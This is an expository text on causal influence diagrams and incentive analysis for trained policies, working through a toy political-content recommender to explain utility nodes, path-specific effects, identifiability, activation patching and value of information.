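# What causal incentive analysis loses when a trained policy is modelled without a utility node

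## Causal models, policies and utility nodes

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem in which nodes are variables and arrows run from causes to effects. Some nodes are marked as decision nodes, which represent an agent's choices, or as utility nodes, which represent quantities that the modeller assumes those choices maximise on average. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead used them to predict the behaviour of a machine-learning system trained on a known objective. The predictions cover which facts the system would gain from knowing, which changes in its surroundings would alter its actions, and which variables it would gain from influencing.

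*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) separates causal models of agents from causal models of incentives. In a causal model of an agent, the modeller labels each variable as a decision, a utility or another type. A causal model of incentives adds concepts such as incentive and intent, whose definitions depend on both the agent's utility and the causal relationships. Without a utility label, at least some of these concepts can no longer be defined.

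The question arises in practice with trained neural networks. A network's weights define a policy, a rule that gives an action (or the probabilities of actions) for each input, but none of the weights is labelled "utility".

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables with a rule for computing each of them. Everitt and colleagues, following Judea Pearl, write it as a tuple ⟨ℰ, V, F, P⟩. V holds the endogenous variables, which the modeller wants to reason about. Each has its own noise term in ℰ, an exogenous variable that represents whatever the model leaves out. F holds one function per endogenous variable, which computes its value from its direct causes (its parents in the graph) and its noise term. P gives the probabilities of the noise values, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The graph has no cycles. The noise is the only source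 of randomness in an SCM, so once the noise terms have their values, applying the functions in order determines every other value.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses U for the noise variables, as much of the causal literature does. From here on, U means utility, as it does in influence diagrams.

One example will serve from here to the end. It is a construction for this text, a stripped-down relative of the content recommender in Everitt and colleagues' paper, and its numbers describe no real platform. A user arrives with an initial interest in politics, S, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A recommender receives S as input and shows either a political post (D = 1) or a neutral one (D = 0). The user's opinion afterwards, O, becomes polarised exactly when the post is political, so O = D. The click rate is

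C = 0.1 + 0.4·[D = S] + 0.3·O,

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Users click more on posts that match their interest, and polarised users click more on anything. A last variable, M, records the match alone: it is 1 when D = S and 0 when it is not. C takes its inputs from S, D and O, while M takes its inputs from S and D, and neither feeds into anything else.

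The trained recommender follows the policy D = S. Uninterested users get neutral posts and click at a rate of 0.5. Interested users get political posts, become polarised, and click at a rate of 0.8. The average click rate is 0.65.

An intervention changes the function that determines one variable and leaves the other functions alone. For example, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). The recommender shows the same difference between seeing and doing. Among users who saw a political post under the trained policy, the average click rate is 0.8, because all of them were already interested. The intervention do(D = 1), in Pearl's notation, shows everyone a political post. It replaces the function D = S with the constant 1, while S remains a fair coin flip. The uninterested half of the users click at a rate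 of 0.4, so the average falls to 0.6.

That was a hard intervention, which fixes a variable at a value. A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with a new one that has the same inputs. Suppose the platform attaches a fact-check that prevents polarisation for a random half of the people who see a political post. The function for O becomes "D times a fair coin", with the coin as O's noise term, and the rest of the model is unchanged. Under the trained policy, the interested users now click at an average rate of 0.65, and the overall click rate drops to 0.575.

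Since the noise terms keep their values when a function changes, one can also work out what would have happened to the same user. The potential response C_{D=0} is the click rate in the model modified by do(D = 0), with the same noise values. For an interested user, C is 0.8 and C_{D=0} is 0.1, because a neutral post neither matches the user's interest nor polarises.

Answering questions like this requires the functions as well as the probabilities. In a variant of the example, each user's opinion O depends on the toss of a fair coin. In one version, O equals the coin whatever the post. In another, O equals the coin under a neutral post and its opposite under a political one. Half of the users end up polarised under either post in both versions, so no experiment on posts could distinguish the versions. Yet the post affects every user's opinion in the second version and no one's in the first.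 Carey uses a sprinkler and a lawn to show more generally that models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about potential responses. Several incentive concepts are defined in terms of potential responses, so their definitions require SCMs.

### Taking the policy out and putting one back

In the SCM above, the recommender's rule is one function among several. To treat it as a choice, remove it.

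Everitt and colleagues define a causal influence diagram (CID) as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are decision nodes, utility nodes or ordinary nodes, which they call structure nodes and others call chance nodes. Drawings usually show decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. Arrows into a decision, called information links, show what the agent may take into account when it acts. The link from S to D means that the recommender can use the user's interest but doesn't have to. A CID contains no numbers, and many different sets of functions fit the same graph.

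A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds to a CID a noise term for every variable, probabilities for the noise, and a function for every variable except the decision. The utility variables must be real-valued. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the construction in 2002 under another name. Carey describes a SCIM as essentially an SCM with some variables designated as decisions and others as utilities, where the decisions have no functions until the agent selects them.

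A policy π fills the gap. It maps the decision's parents, together with the decision's own noise term, to an action, and the noise term is there so that a policy can randomise. Inserting π into a SCIM gives

M_π = ⟨ℰ, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩,

which is an ordinary SCM with a complete set of functions. Interventions and potential responses then work exactly as before. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe the same step as turning a decision variable into a state variable governed by a decision rule. Their models can have gaps elsewhere too, since a variable without parents may lack both a function and a probability distribution, and in that case the modeller must supply its value along with the policy before an SCM results.

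The recommender has four policies that do not randomise. Inserting each of them in turn gives four SCMs and these averages:

| Policy | Click rate (C) | Share of posts that match (M) | Share of users polarised (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the interest (D = S) | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always political | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always neutral | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Oppose the interest (D = 1 − S) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

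Once inserted, a policy is treated like any other function, so it doesn't change when an intervention changes something else. Levine's example is a thermostat whose output has been rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. Its rule is still "call for more when the temperature drops", so it now cools the room when the room is already getting colder. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use "agent" to mean a map that supplies a policy for every possible shift in the environment. Such an agent could respond to the rewiring with a new rule, but a single policy inserted into a SCIM doesn't include a map for choosing one.

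### What the utility mark does

The first use of a utility node is to rank policies, which the table alone does not do. An optimal policy maximises 𝔼_π[U], the expected utility (or the expected sum of utilities, if there are several utility nodes) in the SCM that the policy produces. If C is marked as the utility, the policies rank in the order in which the table lists them. If M is marked instead, matching still comes first, but "always political" and "always neutral" tie. If a designer instead added a utility node equal to 1 − O, which rewards the absence of polarisation, "always neutral" would come first. The functions for S, O, C and M are the same in all three cases.

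The second use of the utility node is as an endpoint for graphical tests of incentives. Everitt and colleagues prove that the shape of a CID is often enough to rule out an incentive, whatever the functions are, and their tests all involve paths to a utility node. One test checks for a directed path from the decision through some variable to a utility. Another uses d-separation to check whether an observation is independent of the utility given the decision and the other observations. If C is marked as the utility, the path D → O → C runs through the user's opinion, so the first test leaves open an incentive to influence opinions. If M is marked instead, no path from O reaches the utility, so the test rules that incentive out. A graph without a utility node has just as many paths, but the tests can't be applied because no endpoint is specified.

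### Two separate losses

Someone who models a trained recommender as a plain mechanism usually fixes the policy and drops the utility mark in one step, but these are separate changes, and each has its own drawbacks.

| | A utility is marked | No utility is marked |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is open | A SCIM. One can compute every policy's effects, rank the policies, find the best attainable expected utility and apply the incentive definitions. | A family of SCMs, one per policy. One can compute every policy's effects but rank none, so no policy counts as optimal. |
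| A policy fills the decision | An SCM with a score. One can compute this policy's expected utility and how much of it depends on a given causal path. Whether another policy would do better is a question for the open model. | A bare mechanism. One can compute the effects of interventions, including the part that travels along chosen paths, and the policy's responses to its inputs. There is no score. |

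Benthall and Lujan give an example of the top right cell. They build a model of a household's finances out of parts, and in one part a consumer chooses what share of savings to put into a risky asset. That part has a decision, a constraint on it (the share must lie between 0 and 1) and equations for the return, but no utility node. One can use it to work out the distribution of returns for any share, but not to find the best share. To do that, they join the part to a second one in which consumption yields utility, and then rank the options by the value of having wealth in the next period.

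An example for the bottom left cell is the recommender with C marked as utility and the policy D = S inserted, which has an expected utility of 0.65. Whether 0.65 is good depends on the other three rows of the policy table, which a model with the policy already in place does not show. Benthall and Lujan also mention a partial case, in which the modeller turns an agent's rule for updating its memory into a fixed function but can leave its spending decision open and its utility marked.

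The fixed policy is much easier to reverse than the loss of the utility mark. Replacing one policy with another is formally a soft intervention on D, so anyone who has the full SCM, and knows that D is the variable to vary and S its permitted input, can try all four policies and rebuild the top row of the table. No intervention restores the utility mark, because changing the functions in the recommender's SCM, one at a time or all together, never gives a reason to call C the utility and M a by-product. That choice has to be based on something outside the functions, such as the history of how the system was built or an assumption about what it is for.

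Reversing the fixed policy requires the functions, which a log of the recommender's behaviour would not supply. Under D = S, the log contains only interested users shown political posts, who click at a rate of 0.8, and uninterested users shown neutral posts, who click at a rate of 0.5. The click rate of 0.1 for interested users shown neutral posts would have to come from an experiment or from knowledge of how users behave.

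The utility mark is also distinct from the variable that carries it. Removing the mark from C leaves C in the graph with the same parents and the same function. Its average is still 0.65, and forcing political posts on everyone still lowers it to 0.6. The only structural change is that C may now have outgoing arrows, which utility nodes lack by convention, so the modeller can let clicks feed into advertising revenue. A reward signal can likewise remain in the model of a deployed system as an ordinary measured variable.

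Whether the reward should be drawn as a utility node, marked by a diamond, depends on whose objective the diagram is meant to show. For Friedl and colleagues, the utility node represents the training objective, which the developers specify, and the policy is what the system learns. Levine adds that a system trained by reinforcement learning often does not adopt its reward as the utility it effectively pursues once deployed, especially where deployment differs from training. A modeller can therefore know exactly which reward produced a network, keep that reward in the graph, measure all of the policy's effects on it, and still lack grounds for drawing it as the deployed system's utility node.

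## Causal effects and path-specific effects of a fixed policy

Measuring a causal effect requires choosing a cause, two values of it to compare, and an outcome. The outcome can be any variable in the model, whether or not it is marked as a utility. For the trained recommender, it could be clicks (C), opinions (O) or matches (M).

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of changing a cause X from a reference value x* to a new value x is the difference it makes to the average outcome:

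TE = 𝔼[Y_{X=x}] − 𝔼[Y_{X=x*}].

Changing the post from its reference value, neutral (D = 0), to political (D = 1) raises an interested user's click rate from 0.1 to 0.8, a total effect of 0.7. The same change lowers an uninterested user's click rate from 0.5 to 0.4, a total effect of −0.1.

The post may affect clicks in two ways, by matching the user's interest (D → C) and by polarising the user (D → O → C). *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) showed how to separate such routes in models of any form, whereas earlier methods relied on linear equations. Its definitions use nested potential responses. Let O_{x*} be the opinion a user would hold after the reference post, and O_x the opinion after the new one.

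- The natural direct effect is 𝔼[C_{x, O_{x*}}] − 𝔼[C_{x*}]. The post changes, and the opinion stays as the reference post would have left it.
- The natural indirect effect is 𝔼[C_{x*, O_x}] − 𝔼[C_{x*}]. The post stays at its reference value, and the user gets the opinion that the new post would have produced.

| Change from a neutral to a political post | Total effect on clicks | Direct | Through opinion |
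|---|---|---|---|
| Interested users (S = 1) | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Uninterested users (S = 0) | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Average over all users | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

The bottom row could be misleading on its own. The direct effect averages to zero because political posts gain a match with half of the users and lose it with the other half, but matching matters a good deal to every user.

Pearl contrasts natural effects with controlled ones, which hold the intermediate variable at a level the analyst picks. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works on this patient only in combination with aspirin. If the patient's aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, the treatment does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor fixes the aspirin at a normal dose, the treatment works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. Natural effects are suited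 to asking what would happen if one route were switched off and the rest left alone. For example, a drug company might want to know how well its drug would work if the drug no longer caused headaches. In the recommender, a fact-check that prevented all polarisation would switch off the route through opinion, and interested users who saw political posts would click at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

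In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the formula for C adds one term for the match and another for the opinion. Suppose instead that polarised users click more only on political posts, so that the last term becomes 0.3·D·O. For an interested user, the total effect is still 0.7 and the direct effect is still 0.4, but the natural indirect effect is now zero, because polarisation doesn't increase clicks on neutral posts. The remaining 0.3 comes from the interaction between the post and the opinion.

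By Pearl's general rule, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the variant, keeping the political post and removing only the polarisation lowers clicks by 0.3, so the total effect is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The size of "the effect through opinion" is therefore either 0 or 0.3, depending on which post is the reference.

### Effects along longer paths

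Pearl defines a path-specific effect for graphs with more than two routes. The analyst selects a set of arrows, g. Each variable's function receives new values along the arrows in g and, along every other arrow, the values its inputs would have had under the reference. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this modified model.

This makes it possible to trace influence through the policy itself. Suppose the user's interest S changes from 0 to 1, and g contains only the path S → D → O → C. The trained policy sets D = S, so an interested user would see a political post and become polarised. The function for C receives this changed opinion O, but still receives S = 0 and D = 0 directly. With the original click formula, the click rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the effect along this path is 0.3.

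The result holds only for this policy, because the policy is one link in that path. Under "always neutral", the effect along the same path is zero because the post doesn't depend on the user's interest. For a user with a given interest, the post has the same effect on clicks under both policies.

These definitions allow the analyst to choose a utility as the outcome. Everitt and colleagues define instrumental control incentives with a nested response of this kind, evaluated under optimal policies. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train agents to maximise a path-specific effect.

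### The effect of a whole policy

The overall effect of a trained policy π on an outcome Y, relative to a reference policy π₀, is 𝔼_π[Y] − 𝔼_{π₀}[Y]. For the recommender, each term appears in the earlier table of four policies. We can calculate user by user how much of the effect on clicks passes through opinion, because the trained and reference policies give different posts to only half of the users.

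| Effect of D = S relative to | Share of users polarised | Click rate | Click rate, direct part | Click rate, part through opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | +0.5 | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Always political | −0.5 | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 |

The trained recommender polarises half of its users compared with one that shows only neutral posts, but spares half of them from polarisation compared with one that shows only political posts. The causal model gives no reason to prefer either reference. A regulator asking about harm to users might choose the recommender that shows only neutral posts, or the one that the platform ran before.

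Even a reference policy that seems to lack a purpose can have effects. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The trained policy's measured effect excludes this drift if the reference is the random policy, but includes it if the reference is showing users nothing.

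A retrospective analysis of a single case naturally compares alternatives with what actually happened. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) build an SCM by combining a decision process with the fixed policies of everyone acting in it. They treat rewards as part of the state, so the model has no separate utility node. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. About 0.374 of that effect (45.6%) comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 (54.4%) from the change in the patient's condition. As in Pearl's rule, the second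 part is the effect of a reverse change with its sign flipped, because otherwise the two parts might not add up to the total effect.

### When experiments are enough

A real platform would have to estimate these effects from data, and it cannot show the same user a political post and a neutral post in identical circumstances.

A randomised experiment is enough to estimate the total effect of the post. The direct effect is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often users would click if they saw a political post but held the opinion that a neutral post would have left them with. If the noise terms for opinion and clicks are independent, the platform can estimate this click rate from two experiments. In the first, it shows users neutral posts and records their opinions. In the second, it sets the post and the opinion separately, for instance by attaching a fact-check that prevents polarisation,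 and records clicks. It then averages the click rates for political posts at each opinion, weighted by how common that opinion was in the first experiment. Pearl proves that this method works in any acyclic model with independent noise terms.

For longer paths it can fail. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the exact condition. A variable R, other than the cause, is a recanting witness if

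- a directed path in g leads from the cause to R,
- a directed path in g leads from R to the outcome, and
- another directed path leads from R to the outcome but is not in g.

If there is a recanting witness R, no collection of experiments on the model's variables determines the path-specific effect. R is called a recanting witness because it must behave on one path as if the cause had changed and on the other as if it had not, like a witness who changes their story. Experiments do determine the effect when there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent.

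The smallest failing graph has four variables, connected by Z → R, R → Y and R → V → Y, and g leaves out one of the two routes from R to Y. The recommender contains this graph, with S as the cause (Z), D as the witness (R), O as the intermediate variable (V) and C as the outcome (Y). The effect along S → D → O → C requires the post, D, to take its new value where it shapes opinions and its old value where it matches interests.

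Applying the earlier coin example to the recommender's policy instead of the user's opinion shows how this goes wrong. Policy A shows a political post whenever a fair coin lands heads, whatever the user's interest. Policy B does the same for uninterested users but shows interested users a political post on tails. Both policies show political posts to half of each group, so every experiment on S, D, O and C gives the same results for both. In the variant where polarised users click more only on political posts, the effect along S → D → O → C is zero under A, because a change of interest never changes a user's post. Under B, a change of interest always changes the post, so the half of uninterested users who would have seen a political post lose the polarisation that raised their clicks by 0.3, and the average effect is −0.15. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models,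 which give the same results in every experiment but assign probabilities of 0 and 1/6 to the same path-specific outcome.

The effects of D itself don't have this problem. Opinion can't be a witness because it has only one route to clicks, and D doesn't count because it is the cause. Avin and colleagues show that every effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause.

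Their medical example includes one effect that can be identified and one that can't. The drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know the effect of AZT on survival with the influence of antibiotics switched off. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness and the effect can't be identified. The effect with the influence of painkillers switched off can be identified, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

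Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but reverse it, writing that an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such node. This seems to be a slip in wording, because they then name such a node in their own graph, the state of the environment one step after the action. They conclude, in line with the original theorem, that effects over more than one time step can't be identified from experiments.

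Further knowledge or assumptions can settle what experiments leave open. The platform owns the recommender's code, so it can run the policy twice with the same random seed, changing only the user's interest, and see whether it has policy A or policy B. If the users are simulated too, it can do the same for opinions and clicks. Farquhar and colleagues rely on assumptions of this sort in simulation, and note that weaker ones sometimes give bounds. Linear models are another exception. With the original click formula, in which opinion adds 0.3, A and B both have an average effect of zero along the path. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume "noise monotonicity", which means roughly that a higher noise value never lowers a variable in one situation while raising it in another. Policy A satisfies this assumption, but policy B doesn't. Data from a decision process of the kind they study can't refute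 the assumption, because every such process has a model that satisfies it.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops an alternative theory of direct and indirect effects without nested counterfactuals, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. The theory agrees closely with Pearl's approach except where there is a recanting witness.

All of this assumes that the graph is correct. Suppose that some users follow the news closely, which makes them quicker both to polarise and to click. If the graph omits this habit, the noise terms for O and C are no longer independent, and anyone comparing polarised with unpolarised users would attribute to opinion some clicks that the habit caused. Omitting a variable on the path causes a different error. An analyst who never measured opinions would still find the correct total effect of 0.7 for interested users, but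 would report all of it as direct.

### Opening up the policy

So far we have treated the policy as a single function. If it is a neural network, it is also a large causal model, with the input as the cause, the activations (the numbers each layer computes) as intermediate variables, and the output as the outcome. Researchers know all of its functions and can run it on the same input as often as they like, so they can compute a nested response in three runs, even though no one could observe such a response in a patient.

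The usual technique is activation patching. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher stores an activation from the first run and inserts it at the same place in a new run on the Colosseum prompt. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry some of the difference between the two prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces this work to a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, who applied causal mediation analysis (the study of direct and indirect effects) to gender bias in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

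Path patching does the same for a single connection between two components, i → j. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the researcher replaces only what i passes to j and measures the change in some score of the output. An automated method called ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, deleting every connection whose replacement changes the score by less than a threshold. Researchers call the remaining network a circuit. The researcher chooses the score, such as how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and doesn't have to assume that the network maximises it.

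Even when the functions are known, a path-specific effect depends on the choice of reference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of patching that researchers often treat as interchangeable. "Denoising" starts from the altered prompt and restores one component to its original value, which gives Pearl's natural indirect effect with the altered prompt as the reference. "Noising" starts from the original prompt and corrupts the component, which gives the same quantity plus an interaction term. In the variant recommender, for an interested user, adding polarisation under a neutral post does not change clicks, while removing it under a political post changes them by 0.3, a difference due entirely to interaction.

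They used each method to rank the attention heads (components that move information between words) of several language models. The rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation was only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on a task of completing a sentence with the correct name, and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on a task about which of two years is later. A list of a network's most important components can therefore depend heavily on which prompt was the starting point.

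Patching components one at a time also misses some mechanisms altogether. In the name task, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the main heads are knocked out, so patching one backup head changes little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads hurt performance less than patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) looks for such interactions by patching groups of components while holding different sets of other components at their values from the starting run, then averaging the results.

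Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a network's whole computation. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, maps its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether interventions on the two have matching effects. Suppose the recommender receives a browsing history instead of S, and the hypothesis is that it first infers the user's interest and then shows a matching post. The researcher takes the activations that supposedly represent interest from a run for a user interested in politics and inserts them into a run for a user who isn't. If the hypothesis is right, the output should switch to a political post. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the small model's prediction.

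A high average can hide a group of inputs on which the hypothesis fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the inputs into regions where a hypothesis holds well and regions where it does not. There may also be more than one acceptable hypothesis. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations are unique, and suggests stricter criteria based on causal abstraction as one response.

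Most of these methods were developed for language models, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their network has no built-in model of the game it plays, Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes predicted these directions far better from the network's activations than from the raw board, which suggests that the network represents its future moves.

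Bush and colleagues tested whether those representations affect behaviour by building levels with a short and a long solution. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probes' vectors to its activations so that it would represent the long route as its plan, and counted a success when it solved the level by that route. They used two types of level, with 200 levels of each type made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs into eight versions each. They repeated the test with five sets of probes and used vectors from untrained probes as a baseline.

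| Intervention on the third layer | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Make the agent push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result was weakest for box pushes in the first layer, where the trained probes scored 56.2% and the random baseline 31.5%. The random baselines also varied widely between sets of probes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points for walking in the third layer. Even so, the trained probes' lead in the third layer is strong evidence that the plan representations help determine the route.

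These numbers are not natural indirect effects, because the added vectors need not match any activations that a real board would produce. The experiment shows that the representations can steer the policy, but not how much they contribute in ordinary play. Bush and colleagues also require that a planning agent evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, which is the part of their definition closest to having a utility. Their evidence that the agent does this is more qualitative. In some levels, the plan read out by the probes starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one that works.

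## Value of information and response incentives

Value of information compares the best policy that has a piece of information with the best policy that lacks it, so it depends on what counts as best. A causal effect, by contrast, describes what a given policy does. The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced value of information in 1966 as a way to work out what is worth finding out before making a choice.

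### The best score with and without an observation

Let V* be the highest expected utility any policy can reach, max_π 𝔼_π[U]. An observation X is material if deleting the information link X → D lowers V*.

An agent may also gain from knowing something it doesn't observe. To cover these cases, the modeller adds the link X → D and then checks whether X is material. The value of information is the difference between the two maxima:

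VoI(X) = V* with the link X → D − V* without it.

Everitt and colleagues consider only whether the difference is positive. Carey calculates its size in an example where a player wins one unit of utility for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. The player expects 0.5 when guessing blind and 1 after seeing the coin, so seeing it is worth 0.5. X can't be a descendant of D, because the new link would then create a cycle. For instance, the recommender can't base its choice of post on the opinion that the post will produce.

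Suppose clicks are the recommender's utility. If it observes S, its best policy is D = S, with an expected utility of 0.65. If it doesn't, it can only show political posts to a random share p of users, with an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.3p. This is highest at p = 1 ("always political"), where it equals 0.60. The value of observing S is therefore 0.05. Interested users see a political post under both policies, so the gain comes entirely from uninterested users, who click on neutral posts at a rate of 0.5 and political ones at 0.4.

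A different utility gives a different answer:

| Utility | Best score with S | Best score without S | Value of observing S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (C) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Matches (M) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No polarisation (1 − O) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of these values could be negative, because a policy can always ignore an input, but this isn't guaranteed when other agents are involved. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in a post in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* that an adversary who knows you have more information might act more cautiously and leave you worse off.

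### Finding the answer in the graph

The graph alone is sometimes enough to show that an observation is worthless. The test uses d-separation, which determines whether a path can carry information between two variables once we know the values of some others. There are three cases:

- In a chain (A → B → C), knowing B blocks the path.
- In a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B also blocks the path.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), the path is blocked *unless* we know B or one of its descendants.

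If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are d-separated, and they are independent given what we know, whatever the functions are.

An observation X is nonrequisite for a decision D if D and the other observations d-separate X from every utility node downstream of D, and requisite otherwise. A graph admits positive value of information for X if at least one set of functions compatible with the graph gives X a positive value. Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 9 states that a graph with one decision admits positive value of information for X if and only if X is requisite once the link X → D is in place.

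If clicks are the utility, the arrow S → C leaves an open path, so S is requisite. If the utility is 1 − O, the only path that could carry information runs through D, and conditioning on D blocks it.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to stay fit. The right number depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't measure. It sees a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. The step count is requisite because it carries information about activity, but the distance estimate is nonrequisite because it adds nothing to the step count. Activity can have value of information even though the system can't measure it.

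A collider can make one variable useful only in combination with another. Suppose the recommender receives E, an encrypted version of S that equals S if a secret coin K landed tails and 1 − S if it landed heads. K is unrelated to politics or clicks, and E alone reveals nothing about S. Together they reveal S, so a recommender that already sees E would gain 0.05 from seeing K. Knowing E, the collider, opens the path K → E ← S → C.

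Theorem 9 says that a nonrequisite variable has no value of information, which follows from d-separation and was already known. It also says that a requisite variable can have value of information. This is harder to prove, because an open path from a variable X to the utility shows only that the utility may depend on X, not that knowing X would lead to better choices. Everitt and colleagues prove it by constructing suitable functions for any graph with an open path. In the simplest case, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the utility is X·D, where D is the agent's decision. An agent that sees X can get a utility of 1 every time, while one that doesn't gets 0 on average.

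Even with an open path, an observation may have no value under the model's actual functions. For example, if polarisation raised the click rate by 0.4 instead of 0.3, uninterested users would click at a rate of 0.5 on either post. "Always political" would then do as well as D = S, so observing S would have no value, even though the graph would be the same.

### What a fixed policy does to the definition

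This definition doesn't apply to a bare mechanism, which has no utility and therefore no V* to compute. Its policy is also fixed, so the modeller can't simply add or remove information links.

Everitt and colleagues note that adding a link to D in a SCIM doesn't require changing any function, because D doesn't have one yet. In the trained recommender, D already has the function D = S. Suppose the platform wants to know what the user's age would be worth to it. If the modeller extends the rule so that it ignores age, then age is worth nothing by construction. If the modeller writes a new rule that uses age, the answer depends on which rule they write. Deleting the link from S causes a similar problem, since D = S doesn't specify an action without S as an input.

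In a SCIM, maximisation selects the best policy for each version of the model, with the observation and without it. This is why Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that value of information makes sense only if the agent would adapt to having or lacking the observation.

### Scrambling an input

An engineer who has only the trained recommender can still test how much its results depend on S. One common test is to scramble the input, giving the policy the interest of another user chosen at random. The recommender still shows political posts to half of the users, but its posts now match their interests only half of the time. The average click rate is

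0.1 + 0.4·0.5 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.45,

which is 0.20 lower than before. This loss is four times the value of information, because the scrambled recommender goes on using a rule that no longer makes sense. A recommender optimised to work without S would show everyone political posts and earn 0.60. So 0.05 of the loss is unavoidable without S, and the other 0.15 comes from keeping the old policy.

If a policy is optimal for clicks, scrambling an input always costs at least as much as the input's value of information. A policy with a scrambled input is one of the randomised policies available without that input, so it can't do better than the best of them. For other policies, the loss can be smaller than the value of information, or even negative:

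| Policy | Clicks with the true S | Clicks with a scrambled S | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the interest (D = S) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Always political | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Always neutral | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Oppose the interest (D = 1 − S) | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The value of observing S is 0.05 in every row, because it is a property of the decision problem and not of the policy.

The result also depends on what replaces the input. If the engineer feeds the trained recommender a constant S = 0, it shows only neutral posts and loses 0.35. With a constant S = 1, it shows only political posts and loses 0.05. The second loss equals the value of information only because S = 1 happens to turn the trained policy into the best policy without S.

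Statisticians distinguish two similar measures of a variable's importance for prediction. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines importance as the drop in the best achievable predictiveness when the variable is excluded. Like value of information, this involves finding a new optimum, which depends on the chosen measure of predictiveness. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) contrasts this with permutation importance, which keeps the prediction function fixed and shuffles the variable across observations. Suppose a predictor copies a fair coin that shows 0 or 1. Shuffling its input raises its mean squared error from 0 to 0.5. A predictor built without access to the coin would always guess 0.5 and have an error of 0.25.

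Scrambling S works on a bare mechanism because the engineer can measure the effect on any outcome. In the recommender, it halves the share of posts that match, leaves the share of polarised users unchanged, and changes the post for half of the users. These results show how this policy uses S, but not how much S would be worth to a policy that could adapt.

### Responding and having an incentive to respond

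A material observation provides useful information, but it also typically influences what an optimal agent does. Everitt and colleagues extend this second idea to variables that the agent doesn't observe, in a definition with two parts:

- A policy responds to X if, for some intervention do(X = x) and some setting of the noise, the decision differs from what it would have been without the intervention.
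- X has a response incentive if *all optimal policies* respond to X.

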